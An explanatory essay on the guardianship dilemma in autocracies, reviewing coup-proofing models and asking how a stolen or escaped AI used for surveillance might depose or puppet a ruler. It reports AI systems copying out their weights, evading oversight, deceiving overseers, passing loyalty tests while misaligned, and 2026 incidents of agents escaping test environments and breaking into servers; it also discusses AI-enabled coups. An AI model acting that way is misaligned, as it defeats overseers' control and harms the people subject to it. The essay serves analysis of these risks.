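# The guardian dilemma when an autocrat relies on AI for surveillance and coup-proofing

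## What the guardian dilemma is and how a sheltered AI enters it

The guardian dilemma (political scientists usually write "guardianship dilemma") is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, but keeping it weak leaves him exposed to foreign enemies and popular revolt. The force may be an army, a palace guard or a secret police. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) counts this among the oldest problems of government and opens with Machiavelli's warning that a capable mercenary captain will seek his own greatness at his employer's expense, and an incapable one will lose the war. The usual motto, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* ("who will guard the guards themselves?"), comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who was writing about husbands who post guards over their wives. It has long been applied to politics, and Timothy Besley and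 James Robinson used it as the title of a 2010 article on civilian control of the military.

Niger is a modern example. General Abdourahamane Tchiani had headed the presidential guard since 2011, VOA (2023) reported, so he already held the post when Mohamed Bazoum became president in 2021. On Wednesday 26 July 2023, his unit seized Bazoum. The army command declared its support for the soldiers on Thursday, according to DW's *Niger coup bid* (2023). By Friday Tchiani was on state television as the country's new leader, while Bazoum, according to Issoufou and Macaulay's *Niger coup* (2023), was still the captive of his own guards. Bazoum was not an autocrat but the first elected leader in Niger to succeed another since independence in 1960. The dilemma, however, does not depend on how a ruler came to office. The guard's advantage was its closeness to the president, whom it already held when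 the army command took its public position.

### How autocrats lose power

Crowds bring down dictators less often than film of their overthrow suggests. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* examines every authoritarian leader who held office for at least a day and lost it by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This excludes leaders who died naturally, lost an election or a vote of a ruling body, or handed over to an heir. Svolik could establish how 303 of the remaining 316 leaders fell.

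| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him (coup) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal of a ruler by an insider as a coup, whether or not the insider is a soldier. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 therefore counts, as does the officers' overthrow of Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah in 1966. Members of the elite brought down all 205 rulers, but those members were not always guards. The elite are the officers, ministers and party or family figures whose support a ruler needs and who could replace him.

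*How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, differs from Svolik in how it defines a coup and in what it counts as ending. It defines a coup as the work of members of the regime's own military, and it counts the ends of regimes rather than the falls of leaders. A regime is the group in control and its basic rules for choosing leaders, so it may outlast several dictators. When one general from a ruling council displaces another, the book records a new leader and the same regime. Its data and Svolik's therefore measure different things. In Svolik's count of leaders, uprisings and public pressure to democratise together account for about a fifth of the falls.

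Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that popular protest increasingly drives autocrats from power, that the Arab Spring was not an anomaly, and that the share of leaders who fall to coups has shrunk since the Cold War. Svolik's two-thirds figure is an average over six decades, so it probably overstates the role of coups today.

The threats from crowds and insiders are also connected. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a rally in Bucharest that had turned against him. Protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. Svolik uses this case to illustrate the threat from the masses, but the outcome also depended on a decision by the guard. When a guard lets others remove the ruler without seizing power itself, it is standing aside, or being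 disloyal by inaction. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, builds his whole account of the dilemma around this kind of disloyalty. A count of coups alone therefore understates how much a ruler's survival depends on the people who protect him.

Coup-proofing means the measures a ruler takes to make a coup less likely to happen or to succeed. McMahon and Slantchev list several, including setting up rival forces that check one another (counterbalancing), capping budgets, and drawing officers from groups that profit from the existing order, as Saddam Hussein did with Iraq's Sunni Arab minority. Many scholars think such measures make the army somewhat weaker in the field. A state can also do without an army altogether, as Costa Rica does. Some rulers keep an army and still become largely safe from coups. Svolik calls them established autocrats, men who have gathered so much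 power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. He observes that they mostly leave office in ways other than a coup. Saddam fell to a foreign occupier, Muammar Qaddafi to an uprising and Joseph Stalin to a stroke. Svolik expects few dictators to gather that much power.

Surveillance appeals to a ruler because, on this record, the danger comes mainly from a small circle of people he knows by name, and they act in secret. Better surveillance also makes his other tools more efficient. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), an overview, explains that it lets a government target repression and favours more precisely, and favours to the elite also help prevent coups. But a secret police that watches the generals has a chief, and somebody must watch him. Software seems to offer a way out of this regress because it has no family ties to the officer corps and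 nobody expects it to seek power.

### A state shelters an AI

Part of this is already common practice. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how machine learning reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. It also describes how states use the results for predictive policing, which lets them move against opponents before they act, and how governments can buy these tools from vendors on an international market.

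A sheltered AI is a hypothetical AI outside its developer's control that runs on a state's hardware and under that state's protection. A state might acquire one by theft, since a trained model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) rates defending weights against the most capable adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security, and adds that a thief could remove the safeguards. The model might also copy itself out of its developer's systems and find a government willing to keep it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites research in which models showed the potential for such steps, including copying out their own weights, setting up rented servers and evading oversight. Either way, the state would gain an ability that it perhaps could not have built.

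The state could then give the AI up to five jobs.

Watching the elite would mean monitoring the messages, calls, payments and movements of generals, ministers and relatives. The AI would learn who meets whom and who has stopped meeting. It could leave a plot out of its reports, or flag a loyal officer as a threat, whether by mistake or, worse, by design. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI outside human control that breaks into camera feeds and private communications to blackmail its opponents. That scenario is conjecture, but an AI assigned to watch the elite would already have this kind of access.

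An AI that analyses reports for the state would read police summaries, intelligence cables, and the reports that provincial officials send to the capital. A ruler who keeps several agencies to check one another has to compare their accounts, and the AI would take over that task. It would see where the agencies contradict one another, and its assessment would determine which of them the government believes.

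As censor, the AI would see what ordinary people and junior officials write and could delete it or leave it up. Either choice matters because people who are unhappy with a regime often do not know how many others are, and they can learn this from a call to protest that stays up for an afternoon.

Deciding what reaches the ruler is a narrower job than analysing reports, but it may matter more. Unlike an analyst's readers, who can go back to the originals, a ruler who sees only the summary cannot check it unless he has some other channel. The AI would choose what went at the top of his morning briefing and what waited until next week, and it would learn from his questions what frightens him.

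The fifth job is directing force, which ranges from assigning patrols and drawing up arrest lists to commanding armed drones. It is the only one that resembles Tchiani's job. The other four give an AI knowledge, and some control over what other people know, but no troops to command.

An autocrat can already buy software for parts of these jobs, so what sets a sheltered AI apart must be his relation to it. He did not train it, so he had no hand in shaping its aims and may have no record of how others shaped them. He also cannot readily inspect those aims. His engineers can copy the weights but cannot read a list of goals from them, and questioning the model and watching how it behaves may mislead them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points to research in which large models deceived their overseers and hid their true objectives. However, CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model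 Evaluation for Beginners* stresses that many of the most worrying examples come from staged experiments, in which researchers deliberately give a model conflicting instructions or threaten to shut it down. Such tests show that an AI could pass inspection while misaligned, that is, while pursuing aims that differ from those of the people it is meant to serve. They do not show how likely a particular stolen model is to do so. If one did, it would fit the description in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which treats such a system as an insider, like an officer who misuses access that his employer gave him.

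A ruler who relies on a stolen model also has no accountable maker to turn to. In the AI incidents of 2026, by contrast, each injured party could confront a company that was able to change the model or withhold it. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI system had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, according to AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed incidents of their own. California has sued OpenAI over the breach, as The New Republic's *California Sues AI Giant Over Rogue Bot Activity* reports. After an OpenAI agent broke into a public health statistics service in Australia, the government there complained that the company took almost three months to disclose it. The legal remedies may prove weak, and some of the experts AP consulted doubt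 that a criminal case could succeed. But OpenAI did scrap the planned October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own tests found that the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks, as Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* recounts.

Shelter also benefits the ruler. A vendor can cut off its customer or spy on him for another government, but a ruler who runs his own copy on his own machines has no vendor. He controls the electricity, too. He then depends on the AI itself instead of on outsiders, unless somebody built a hidden loyalty into the model before he got it, in which case he depends on both.

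As of early October 2026, no state is known to have sheltered an AI in this sense. The closest recent incidents in the news involve companies' own agents, working on tasks and with tools that people had given them. Live Science rejects the idea that such agents are no longer under human control. The surveillance market and the escapes from test environments are documented, but the idea of a state protecting an escaped or stolen model and giving it a place beside the ruler remains conjecture.

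### What "deciding who rules" can mean

A guard can decide who rules in three ways, and an AI with the five jobs would not be equally placed for each.

A guardian can depose the ruler. Tchiani did this by force, and Romania's army did much to bring down its ruler by refusing to shoot. An AI that directs force might do either, and one that only watches might bring the ruler down by not reporting a plot it had detected.

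The AI can choose the ruler's successor, whether the ruler dies naturally or loses power. Hafez al-Asad spent his last years removing potential challengers to his son Bashar and assembling a coalition of old comrades, business figures and party officials to support him. An AI that held files on every possible heir and every member of such a coalition could ruin one candidate and clear another without acting against the ruler. Svolik's table would exclude most such cases because it omits natural deaths and hereditary successions.

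The AI can also make the autocrat a puppet ruler, who keeps his title while the AI in effect makes his decisions. A count of fallen leaders would not include this case, because he stays in office. McMahon and Slantchev's statement of the dilemma covers it, because they describe a guardian strong enough to impose its own preferences, which need not include a change of ruler. Control over what information reaches the ruler matters most here. If he receives one version of events and a short list of options, he may sign whatever the AI would have chosen and believe that he made the decision himself.

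Writers disagree about who would gain from such an arrangement. Some expect the ruler to gain, because an AI that follows orders can replace soldiers and policemen who might refuse them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automated security forces would give governments more power for this reason. Others expect the gain to go to people with access to the AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a small group with privileged or stolen access to an advanced system could carry out a coup that once needed many conspirators. A third group, whose best-known member is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, thinks the AI itself could become the guard that deposes the ruler. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) likewise predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Sceptics think nobody new would gain, because an AI in a dictatorship works from information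 too poor to let it decide who rules.

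## When an armed guard stays loyal

Each of those predictions rests on a view of when a guard turns against the ruler it protects. Political scientists have studied this question mainly in soldiers, often with game-theoretic models in which a ruler and a general each choose what serves them best given what the other will do. Theorists start from the same dilemma but disagree, most of all about threats from outside the government. Some expect these threats to make an army more dangerous to its ruler, and others expect them to keep it loyal.

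### The older claim

The traditional view holds that the worse the threat to a state, the greater the risk of a coup, because a serious threat requires a strong army and a strong army can more easily overthrow the government. A ruler must therefore accept either a higher risk of a coup or a weaker defense against the threat. McMahon and Slantchev find this reasoning in Samuel Huntington's and Samuel Finer's classic studies of soldiers in politics and in much later work, and they think it became so familiar that scholars stopped stating it.

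Some evidence suggests that rulers do face this choice. Powell (2017) examined authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and found that heavily coup-proofed regimes were considerably more likely to suffer a civil war when the risk of a coup was high. When the risk was low, coup-proofing made no difference to the likelihood of conflict. Rulers who fear their officers therefore seem to gain protection from them but become more vulnerable to rebels. The result does not show whether a stronger army would have turned on them.

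Several economists have traced the problem to a ruler's inability to make believable promises. In Besley and Robinson's model, a ruler who cannot commit to a high enough wage avoids a coup by keeping his army small. McMahon and Slantchev object that coups never happen in this model, so it cannot explain real ones. Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argue that soldiers overthrow new democracies because they expect the elected government to cut an army it no longer needs for repression, and they act before it can. McMahon and Slantchev reply that no government can disband an army overnight, so the fear of a coup should keep wages high.

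Michael Desch dissented earlier, arguing in 1999 that civilians control their armies best when the foreign threat is grave and worst when the threat is domestic. McMahon and Slantchev agree that large threats can make an army loyal, but find it unclear why soldiers would have the least influence when the state needs them most.

### Winning the coup and then surviving the enemy

Their answer starts from the fact that an enemy does not go away when the government falls. Soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré of Mali in March 2012, during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters, and the new rulers then faced the same rebellion. Syria had eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970, and its relations with Israel stayed tense throughout. A plotter therefore has to defeat the ruler and then whoever was threatening the ruler.

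A simplified example shows how this can change a guard's mind. It is an illustration and not McMahon and Slantchev's own model. Suppose that a loyal guard earns w if the regime survives, which happens with probability s. A coup succeeds with probability p and brings a prize worth V, but the guard enjoys the prize only if the new regime survives in its turn, with probability q. Failure of any kind brings nothing. The guard is then loyal when

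s × w > p × q × V.

Let the wage be 40, the prize 100 and the chance of a successful coup 0.6.

| Outside threat | s | q | Loyalty pays | A coup pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 × 40 = 38 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 = 54 |
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18 |

Under the strong threat, the guard prefers its wage even though the prize is as large as before and the palace as easy to take. With these payoffs, a coup stops being worthwhile once the old regime is more than one and a half times as likely to survive as the new one would be. A coup that splits the army while the enemy is advancing could create that gap, but the example assumes it. If the strong threat cut both regimes' chances of survival to 0.3, the guard would expect 12 from loyalty and 18 from a coup, so it would still rebel.

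McMahon and Slantchev do not make that assumption. Their general commands the same army against the enemy whether or not he has been loyal, so his chance of winning is the same either way. A fixed loss from attempting a coup deters him, and he bears it even if the enemy later destroys everything he has won. Before subtracting that loss, in the numbers above with s and q equal, a coup is worth 19 more than loyalty when both are 0.95 and only 6 more when both are 0.3. If the loss is 10, a coup leaves him better off than loyalty under the weak threat and worse off under the strong one.

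Their game has three steps. The ruler picks a general from some social group and decides how many resources to give him. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Then whoever is in charge faces the outside threat, which may be a rebellion or an invasion, since "outside" means outside the government. Ruling is worth 1, and death or prison is worth 0. A loyal general who survives receives b, his social group's benefit from the existing order, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by c.

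The general's strength F is his competence multiplied by his resources. In any fight, each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1 and the outside threat has a strength of T. The general therefore compares two sums:

- loyalty pays b × F/(F + T);
- a coup pays F/(F + 1) × F/(F + T) − c.

The term F/(F + T), the chance of beating the enemy, appears in both. As T grows, that term shrinks and takes the value of ruling down with it, while c stays where it was. Solving for T, the general is loyal when

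T ≥ (F/c) × [F/(F + 1) − (b + c)].

The right-hand side is the smallest threat that will keep the guard loyal. It rises with F, so the older claim is still right that a stronger army stays loyal only if the enemy poses a greater threat.

For their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25, c at 0.30 and the general's competence at 16, and they compare a threat of 1 with a threat of 4. Against the threat of 4, a ruler who worried only about the enemy would give his general a strength of 4. By the formula, a general with that strength stays loyal if the threat is at least 3.33, so the ruler can arm him fully. Against the threat of 1, the ruler would like to give him a strength of 3, but the general would then stay loyal only if the threat were at least 2. The ruler has to cut the strength to about 2.19, which lowers the army's chance of beating the enemy from 75% to 69%. Although the ruler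 can arm his general fully against the greater threat, he is still worse off under it, because his army has only an even chance of winning.

The article matches these cases with two Arab rulers. Saddam Hussein loosened his controls on the Iraqi army during the war with Iran, when the state's survival was at stake. Muammar Qaddafi faced only moderate outside threats for most of his 42 years in power and deliberately kept his army weak.

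In this model, a general stays loyal, whatever his character, when he would gain less from a coup than from serving the ruler. The ruler can arrange this. He prefers officers from privileged groups because they have more to lose. He also picks the most competent man available and controls him by limiting his resources, since resources cost money and a less competent man would waste them. This contradicts the common belief that dictators must choose between able officers and loyal ones, which Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin formalized in a model of dictators and their viziers.

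### When only the guard knows the danger

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, no coup ever happens if the ruler and the general both know the size of the threat. A ruler who knew a coup was certain would do better to command the army himself, so he hires only a general whose loyalty he can secure. McMahon and Slantchev attribute real coups to the ruler's uncertainty about the threat. Assessing threats is part of a general's job, so he may know how serious the danger is while the ruler has to guess.

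The ruler can be hurt by overestimating the threat or by underestimating it. With the values from the graphs, if he arms the general for a threat of 4 and the real threat is 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 to the general and a coup is worth 0.34, so the general attempts a coup. If the ruler arms him for a threat of 1 and the real threat is 4, the general stays loyal but has about a 35% chance of beating the enemy, compared with 50% for a properly equipped army. In the full solution, a ruler who thinks the threat is probably large makes the army slightly smaller as a hedge but still accepts some risk of a coup. Coups in this model happen when the ruler overestimates the enemy, so the gap between what the general knows and what the ruler knows matters more than the size of the threat.

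A general could close that gap by telling the truth, but he often has reason not to, as McMahon and Slantchev explain in the article's online *Appendix C*. Officers want control over their own budgets and appointments, and a ruler who learned that the threat was only moderate would restrict both. An officer who expects this has a motive to withhold or misrepresent what he knows. The ruler understands that motive, so he doubts the army's assessments even when they are accurate. Many rulers set up rival intelligence services to get a second opinion, but distrust between a ruler and his officers is hard to repair this way. By the Six-Day War of 1967, for example, bad relations with his commanders had left Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser with poor assessments of the threat.

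Restricting officers gives them a reason to lie, but a ruler who lifts the restrictions to win them over may make them strong enough for a coup to be worthwhile. This tradeoff is especially hard for juntas, because the officers who govern cannot deprive the army that put them in power of resources. *Appendix C* therefore predicts purges after coups and, where purges are impractical, more coups.

Victory also endangers the ruler. If only the enemy kept a general loyal, he has no reason to stay loyal once the enemy is beaten, and by then he commands an army built for war. The ruler may be safer if he keeps a rivalry going, or cultivates several enemies so that defeating one still leaves others. Political scientists have long written about leaders who pick fights abroad to rally the public. Here the ruler does so to keep his officers loyal, because the conflict makes a coup too risky.

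The evidence for all this is weaker than the mathematics. McMahon and Slantchev collected data on one question, whether Saddam got rid of able generals once he no longer needed them. They followed the 27 officers who, along with Saddam, made up Iraq's high command in 1987 and 1988, the last two years of the war with Iran. In the first years after the war, eleven kept their posts, eight were promoted, two died and two retired. There is no record of what happened to the other four. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76% of those still alive. This is evidence against the idea that dictators tolerate competence only in wartime, though McMahon and Slantchev call it only suggestive. It does not test whether the enemy kept those men loyal.

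Saddam's appointments before the war fit the theory less well. Many of the party loyalists who led the invasion of 1980 proved incompetent, and he had to replace them. McMahon and Slantchev answer that he sincerely believed that a good Baathist was a good soldier, and they can point to a party slogan that expressed this belief. They may be right, but if any bad appointment can count as an honest mistake, the claim that rulers always want competent generals is hard to refute.

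McMahon and Slantchev cite two statistical studies that found fewer coups during wars and international crises, as their model predicts. Other explanations fit just as well. An army at the front has fewer opportunities to march on the capital, and a crisis may make a ruler's promises to his soldiers more believable. Settling the matter would require measuring how far the ruler and his officers disagree about the threat, which nobody can observe directly. McMahon and Slantchev suggest using the length of time a country has been at peace as a proxy, because the two sides' estimates should diverge when no war corrects them, but they do not run the test. Mali is also an awkward example for them, because although the threat there outlived the government, soldiers seized power during a serious rebellion.

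### Letting the ruler fall

Paine rejects McMahon and Slantchev's assumption that a general whose side loses to the outside threat gets nothing. An army that does not resist an uprising or a rebellion often survives the change of regime intact and serves the new government. It can therefore be disloyal in two ways, by staging a coup or by standing aside, and a threat strong enough to rule out a coup may make standing aside more attractive.

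In the earlier example, loyalty paid 24 and a coup paid 18 under the strong threat. Suppose the guard can also stand aside, in which case the regime is certain to fall and he has a 0.8 chance of surviving the change and earning the same wage of 40 from the new rulers. Standing aside then pays 0.8 × 40 = 32, more than either alternative, so he lets the regime fall. If his chance of surviving is only 0.3, standing aside pays 12 and he fights for the ruler. Because the wage is the same under either regime, he does better by standing aside only if he is more likely to survive the regime's fall than the regime is to survive with his help, which in this example means a chance above 0.6.

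A large threat is not enough on its own to keep the guard loyal. Paine concludes that a competent army will fight for its ruler only against radical movements, which endanger everyone in the regime's elite. If a movement wants to replace the president but will still need his army, the soldiers have little reason to die for him. A competent army is better at defeating rebels, but it is also more likely to survive the ruler's fall. Making the army more competent may therefore do little for him, even if a coup is unlikely, and Paine finds that rulers put competence first only under narrow conditions.

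*Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) compares several of the Arab uprisings of 2011, in which soldiers judged their own prospects very differently. In Tunisia, President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had kept the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics, and its soldiers had few privileges to lose. When protesters overwhelmed his police, the army's chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, defied orders to help, and Ben Ali fled. Egypt's generals had many privileges but still let Hosni Mubarak fall, which Svolik reads as a calculated risk. They then tried to write control of their own budget into the new constitution.

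Syria's officers had much worse prospects under a new regime. The Assads had favoured Alawis, members of their own minority sect, for the key security posts since 1971. Alawi officers had reason to fear that they would fall with the regime, so they fought for it. In terms of the example, their chance of surviving a change of regime was low, partly because the regime had recruited by sect. But even a guard with poor prospects under new rulers may stop fighting once the regime's own prospects are worse. When rebels advanced on Damascus in December 2024, much of the Syrian army gave up without a fight.

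### What armies gain from doing the repression

So far the guard has chosen between loyalty and betrayal, but soldiers can also stay in place and demand more for their support. Svolik's theory centres on this possibility. Police and security agencies handle everyday repression in most dictatorships, but they do not have the numbers or equipment to stop a crowd of several tens of thousands, so a dictator needs soldiers for that. *Preventive Repression* (2018) treats the temptations of police and security agencies in a separate model.

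Arming guards creates what economists call a moral hazard, because the ruler gives them the means to do their job and cannot prevent them from using those means for themselves. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) describes an army that exploits being the only force able to defeat a mass uprising, and demands more institutional independence and a say in policy. Rulers have also paid in money. Svolik compares the businesses that the Egyptian and Syrian armies ran with the gifts that Roman emperors made to the praetorian guard, and quotes David Hume's remark that a despot could drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

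How much an army can extract from a ruler depends on how badly he needs it. A dictator who faces little mass opposition, or who accepts some risk from it, can keep his soldiers weak and obedient. Svolik calls this perfect political control and gives Tunisia before 2011 as an example. The army acted against a national strike in 1978 and later against bread riots, but each time it went straight back to barracks. As a result, nobody saved Ben Ali when the large uprising came.

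When the threat from the masses is unusually great, the ruler has to grant whatever the army asks and governs under what Svolik calls military tutelage. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the army's budget and vetoed a bill that would have enlarged its role in rural schools. The army's chief of staff, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him. Congress complied because it knew that a refusal would bring a coup, and the next president did not challenge the army.

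Overt intervention is most likely between these extremes, where the army is strong enough to make threats but not so indispensable that the ruler always yields. Each side then tests how far the other will go. In 1998 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, was popular after a landslide victory and forced out an army chief who had proposed a council that would give the army a permanent part in security policy. In 1999, when he was less popular and India had defeated Pakistan, he tried to dismiss the next chief, Pervez Musharraf, who deposed him. Sharif was an elected leader, but autocrats bargain with their armies in the same way.

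Svolik predicts from this reasoning that military intervention peaks at intermediate levels of mass threat, and he reports that a large original dataset on interventions supports the prediction. This evidence tests a model's central claim more directly than the Iraqi careers do.

### Sharing power with the guard

A ruler might avoid this contest by giving his commanders a large enough stake in the regime that they don't want to overthrow it. In the example, the guard under the weak threat preferred a coup worth 54 to loyalty worth 38. Raising its wage from 40 to 57 would be just enough to make loyalty the better choice. But the guard also has to believe that the ruler will go on paying. If it sees one chance in ten that he will break his word, he has to offer about 64. Distrust can also reinforce itself, because a ruler who suspects his officers takes precautions that give them reason to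 fear a purge.

Some regimes seem to have escaped this dilemma. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine argue that governments founded by victorious rebels can share power more safely than others. During a long war, a rebel leader has to give his commanders real authority so that the movement can win battles. By the time they take the capital, the leader and his commanders have dealt with one another long enough to believe each other's promises. The rebels also replace the old state's army with their own.

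Meng and Paine collected data on African regimes from 1960 to 2017. Rebel regimes broke down less often than other authoritarian regimes and had fewer coups. They were also more likely to appoint a minister of defence, usually a senior figure from the rebellion. Meng and Paine treat this appointment as a sign that a leader shares power with military elites, because a leader who does not trust his generals can leave the post empty or hold it himself.

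The pattern is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it. A movement that holds together through years of fighting was probably more cohesive than most to begin with, and that cohesion could account for both the appointments and the lack of coups. An established ruler also cannot easily copy the method, because he and the defence minister he appoints will not have fought a war together.

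### Where the models disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over competence. McMahon and Slantchev expect a ruler always to hire the most competent general he can find, while Paine expects him to do so only when the alternative to the regime would be a catastrophe for its officers too. Iraq's high command does not settle the question, because Paine's condition may have held there even after the war ended. Many of the generals came from the favoured Sunni minority and had reason to fear both revolutionary Iran and a revolt by Iraq's Shia majority. A better test would be a country whose officers could expect to prosper under the opposition.

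The theorists also disagree about which side lacks information. In McMahon and Slantchev's account, the ruler knows less about the enemy than the general does. In Svolik's, the army cannot be sure that the government is keeping its side of the bargain, and a coup can follow when soldiers conclude that it is not. McMahon and Slantchev find this less plausible, since an army can see its own budget and usually helps to write the policies that affect it. Both problems could exist in the same country, and a ruler who addressed one, for instance by hiding less from his generals, would still face the other.

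The difference is easiest to miss when threats are very large. McMahon and Slantchev expect few coups then because officers fear the enemy, while Svolik expects few because officers already have what they want, so coup statistics would look the same. An army kept loyal by fear should receive weapons, while an army that has the ruler at its mercy should also gain businesses, legal immunities and a veto over policy. Batista had such a veto in 1936, but a count of coups would miss it because Congress removed the president for him.

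## The view that a loyal AI frees the ruler from his guards

The guard in each of these models wants something for itself, so the ruler has to give up money and authority to keep it loyal. If an AI wanted only what the ruler wanted, he could pay it nothing and arm it as heavily as he liked, because the prize for a coup would be worth nothing to it.

Harari's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) brought an early version of this idea to a wide public. People should fear AI, he wrote in the *Atlantic*, because "it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". He saw no reason why more intelligent machines should become conscious, as they do in science fiction before turning on their makers, and he concluded that AI would strengthen whoever already held power. In his account of the West Bank, algorithms that sift calls, posts and movements help surprisingly few Israeli soldiers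 control about 2.5 million Palestinians. He also imagined a future North Korea in which everyone wears a bracelet that reads blood pressure and brain activity, and anyone who reacts with anger to a picture of Kim Jong Un is sent to the gulag; a ruler could also use such bracelets to monitor his generals.

Harari later came to see AI as a danger to dictators too. The weak point in his 2018 argument is that it ties rebellion to consciousness. A machine without consciousness could still disobey by pursuing an aim that its training gave it by accident. Later writers have put the argument in terms of an AI's goals instead.

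### Why regimes fell in the past

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most thorough case for this view in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they argue, people could build institutions that pursue a fixed goal, whether democratic or tyrannical, for millions of years. They claim that such institutions are feasible, not that they are likely. Their explanation of why governments have not lasted is the part useful to a dictator.

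Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four causes. Foreigners invade, as when Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years. New technologies spread new values, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Leaders age and die, and their successors may want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The fourth cause is rivals. The paper cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would last only four years longer if nobody aged, which suggests that rivals end most dictators' careers before old age does.

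The remaining cause is rebellion from within, which they divide into two kinds. In the first, essential supporters such as the army launch a coup or allow one they could have stopped. In the second, a rebellion succeeds even though those supporters oppose it throughout. They argue that the first kind would disappear if AGI systems that shared the regime's goal did all the critical work, because no human would then have any essential support to withdraw. The second would become implausible once the regime was far stronger than its population.

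Part of that strength would come from surveillance. A regime with more loyal AI systems than subjects could assign one to watch each person all day. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips that together were probably at least as fast as a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year, and watching an elite of 500 just under $44 million. These figures cover only the hardware and assume software that uses it as efficiently as a brain does, but even a poor state could afford to watch its elite.

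They doubt that a regime would need to go so far. If its essential supporters were all reliably loyal machines, it would have little reason even to censor, since people could think what they liked without threatening it. It would mainly have to stop them from acquiring very destructive weapons or escaping its reach.

### Keeping the machine loyal

This view depends on the AI being aligned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an AI aligned with an institution if it pursues the institution's goal competently and fails only by accident. An aligned AI may misjudge a plot, but it never acts to harm the regime. It can still harm innocent people. Harari recounts how, in October 2017, a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "good morning". Facebook's software mistranslated the greeting as "hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him before they discovered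 the error.

Humans are unreliable servants partly because they always want other things, such as survival, status and sex. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that developers with enough time could make an AI far more single-minded. Developers could test it in many simulated emergencies before trusting it with a real one, and they might learn to read its intentions from its computations, neither of which a ruler can do with a general.

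A loyal AI might still change. It has to learn about the world to be useful, and if its values are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, new experience could shift them. The ruler could respond by often resetting each system to a state he had already tested, which he cannot do with a human chief of security. He could also have copies with little experience supervise those with more, or put a question to many copies with slightly different histories and follow the majority. For a serious decision, he could start up an original copy, brief it on the situation and ask for its judgment.

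The institution might test the AI's loyalty by showing a copy of it a staged crisis, or a colleague behaving suspiciously, and seeing whether the copy reported what it saw. But an AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that testers at least as capable as the AI would know about any flaw that might give the test away, and could leave the AI unsure whether the crisis was real.

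Testers cannot fake every signal. An AI might, for example, wait to see the factors of a number so large that nobody can yet factor it. The factors would be easy to check but very hard to find, so no test could include them. The proposed remedies are to supervise the AI more closely whenever something so unprecedented appears, and to use tools that reveal what it is computing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure of this part of their argument than of the rest. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they do not claim to have found and ruled out every way an AI's values could drift.

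### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply a similar idea to the seizure of power. They worry most about democracies but say their account of the risk holds for any political system. Today even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to produce wealth, and this dependence spreads power through society. Advanced AI could replace all these people with systems that have singular loyalty, meaning they openly obey one person rather than an office or the law.

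The ruler would then no longer need anyone's consent. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups, officials have resigned rather than carry out orders, and strikers have brought governments to a halt, but machines could take over the work of all of them. A leader who had taken power with human help could later replace his closest allies. An autocrat would be free of the elite as well as the guards, because the ministers and party figures who could once have removed him would have no troops or ministries that answered to them.

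Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. They expect there will be pressure to make the systems follow the law and ethical norms, especially in armies and governments. One of their scenarios shows how this pressure might fail. As tension with a rival power rises, officials rush to buy robots that can replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some situations they will carry out his illegal orders. An established autocrat would probably face less scrutiny than this leader and could ask for obedience more openly.

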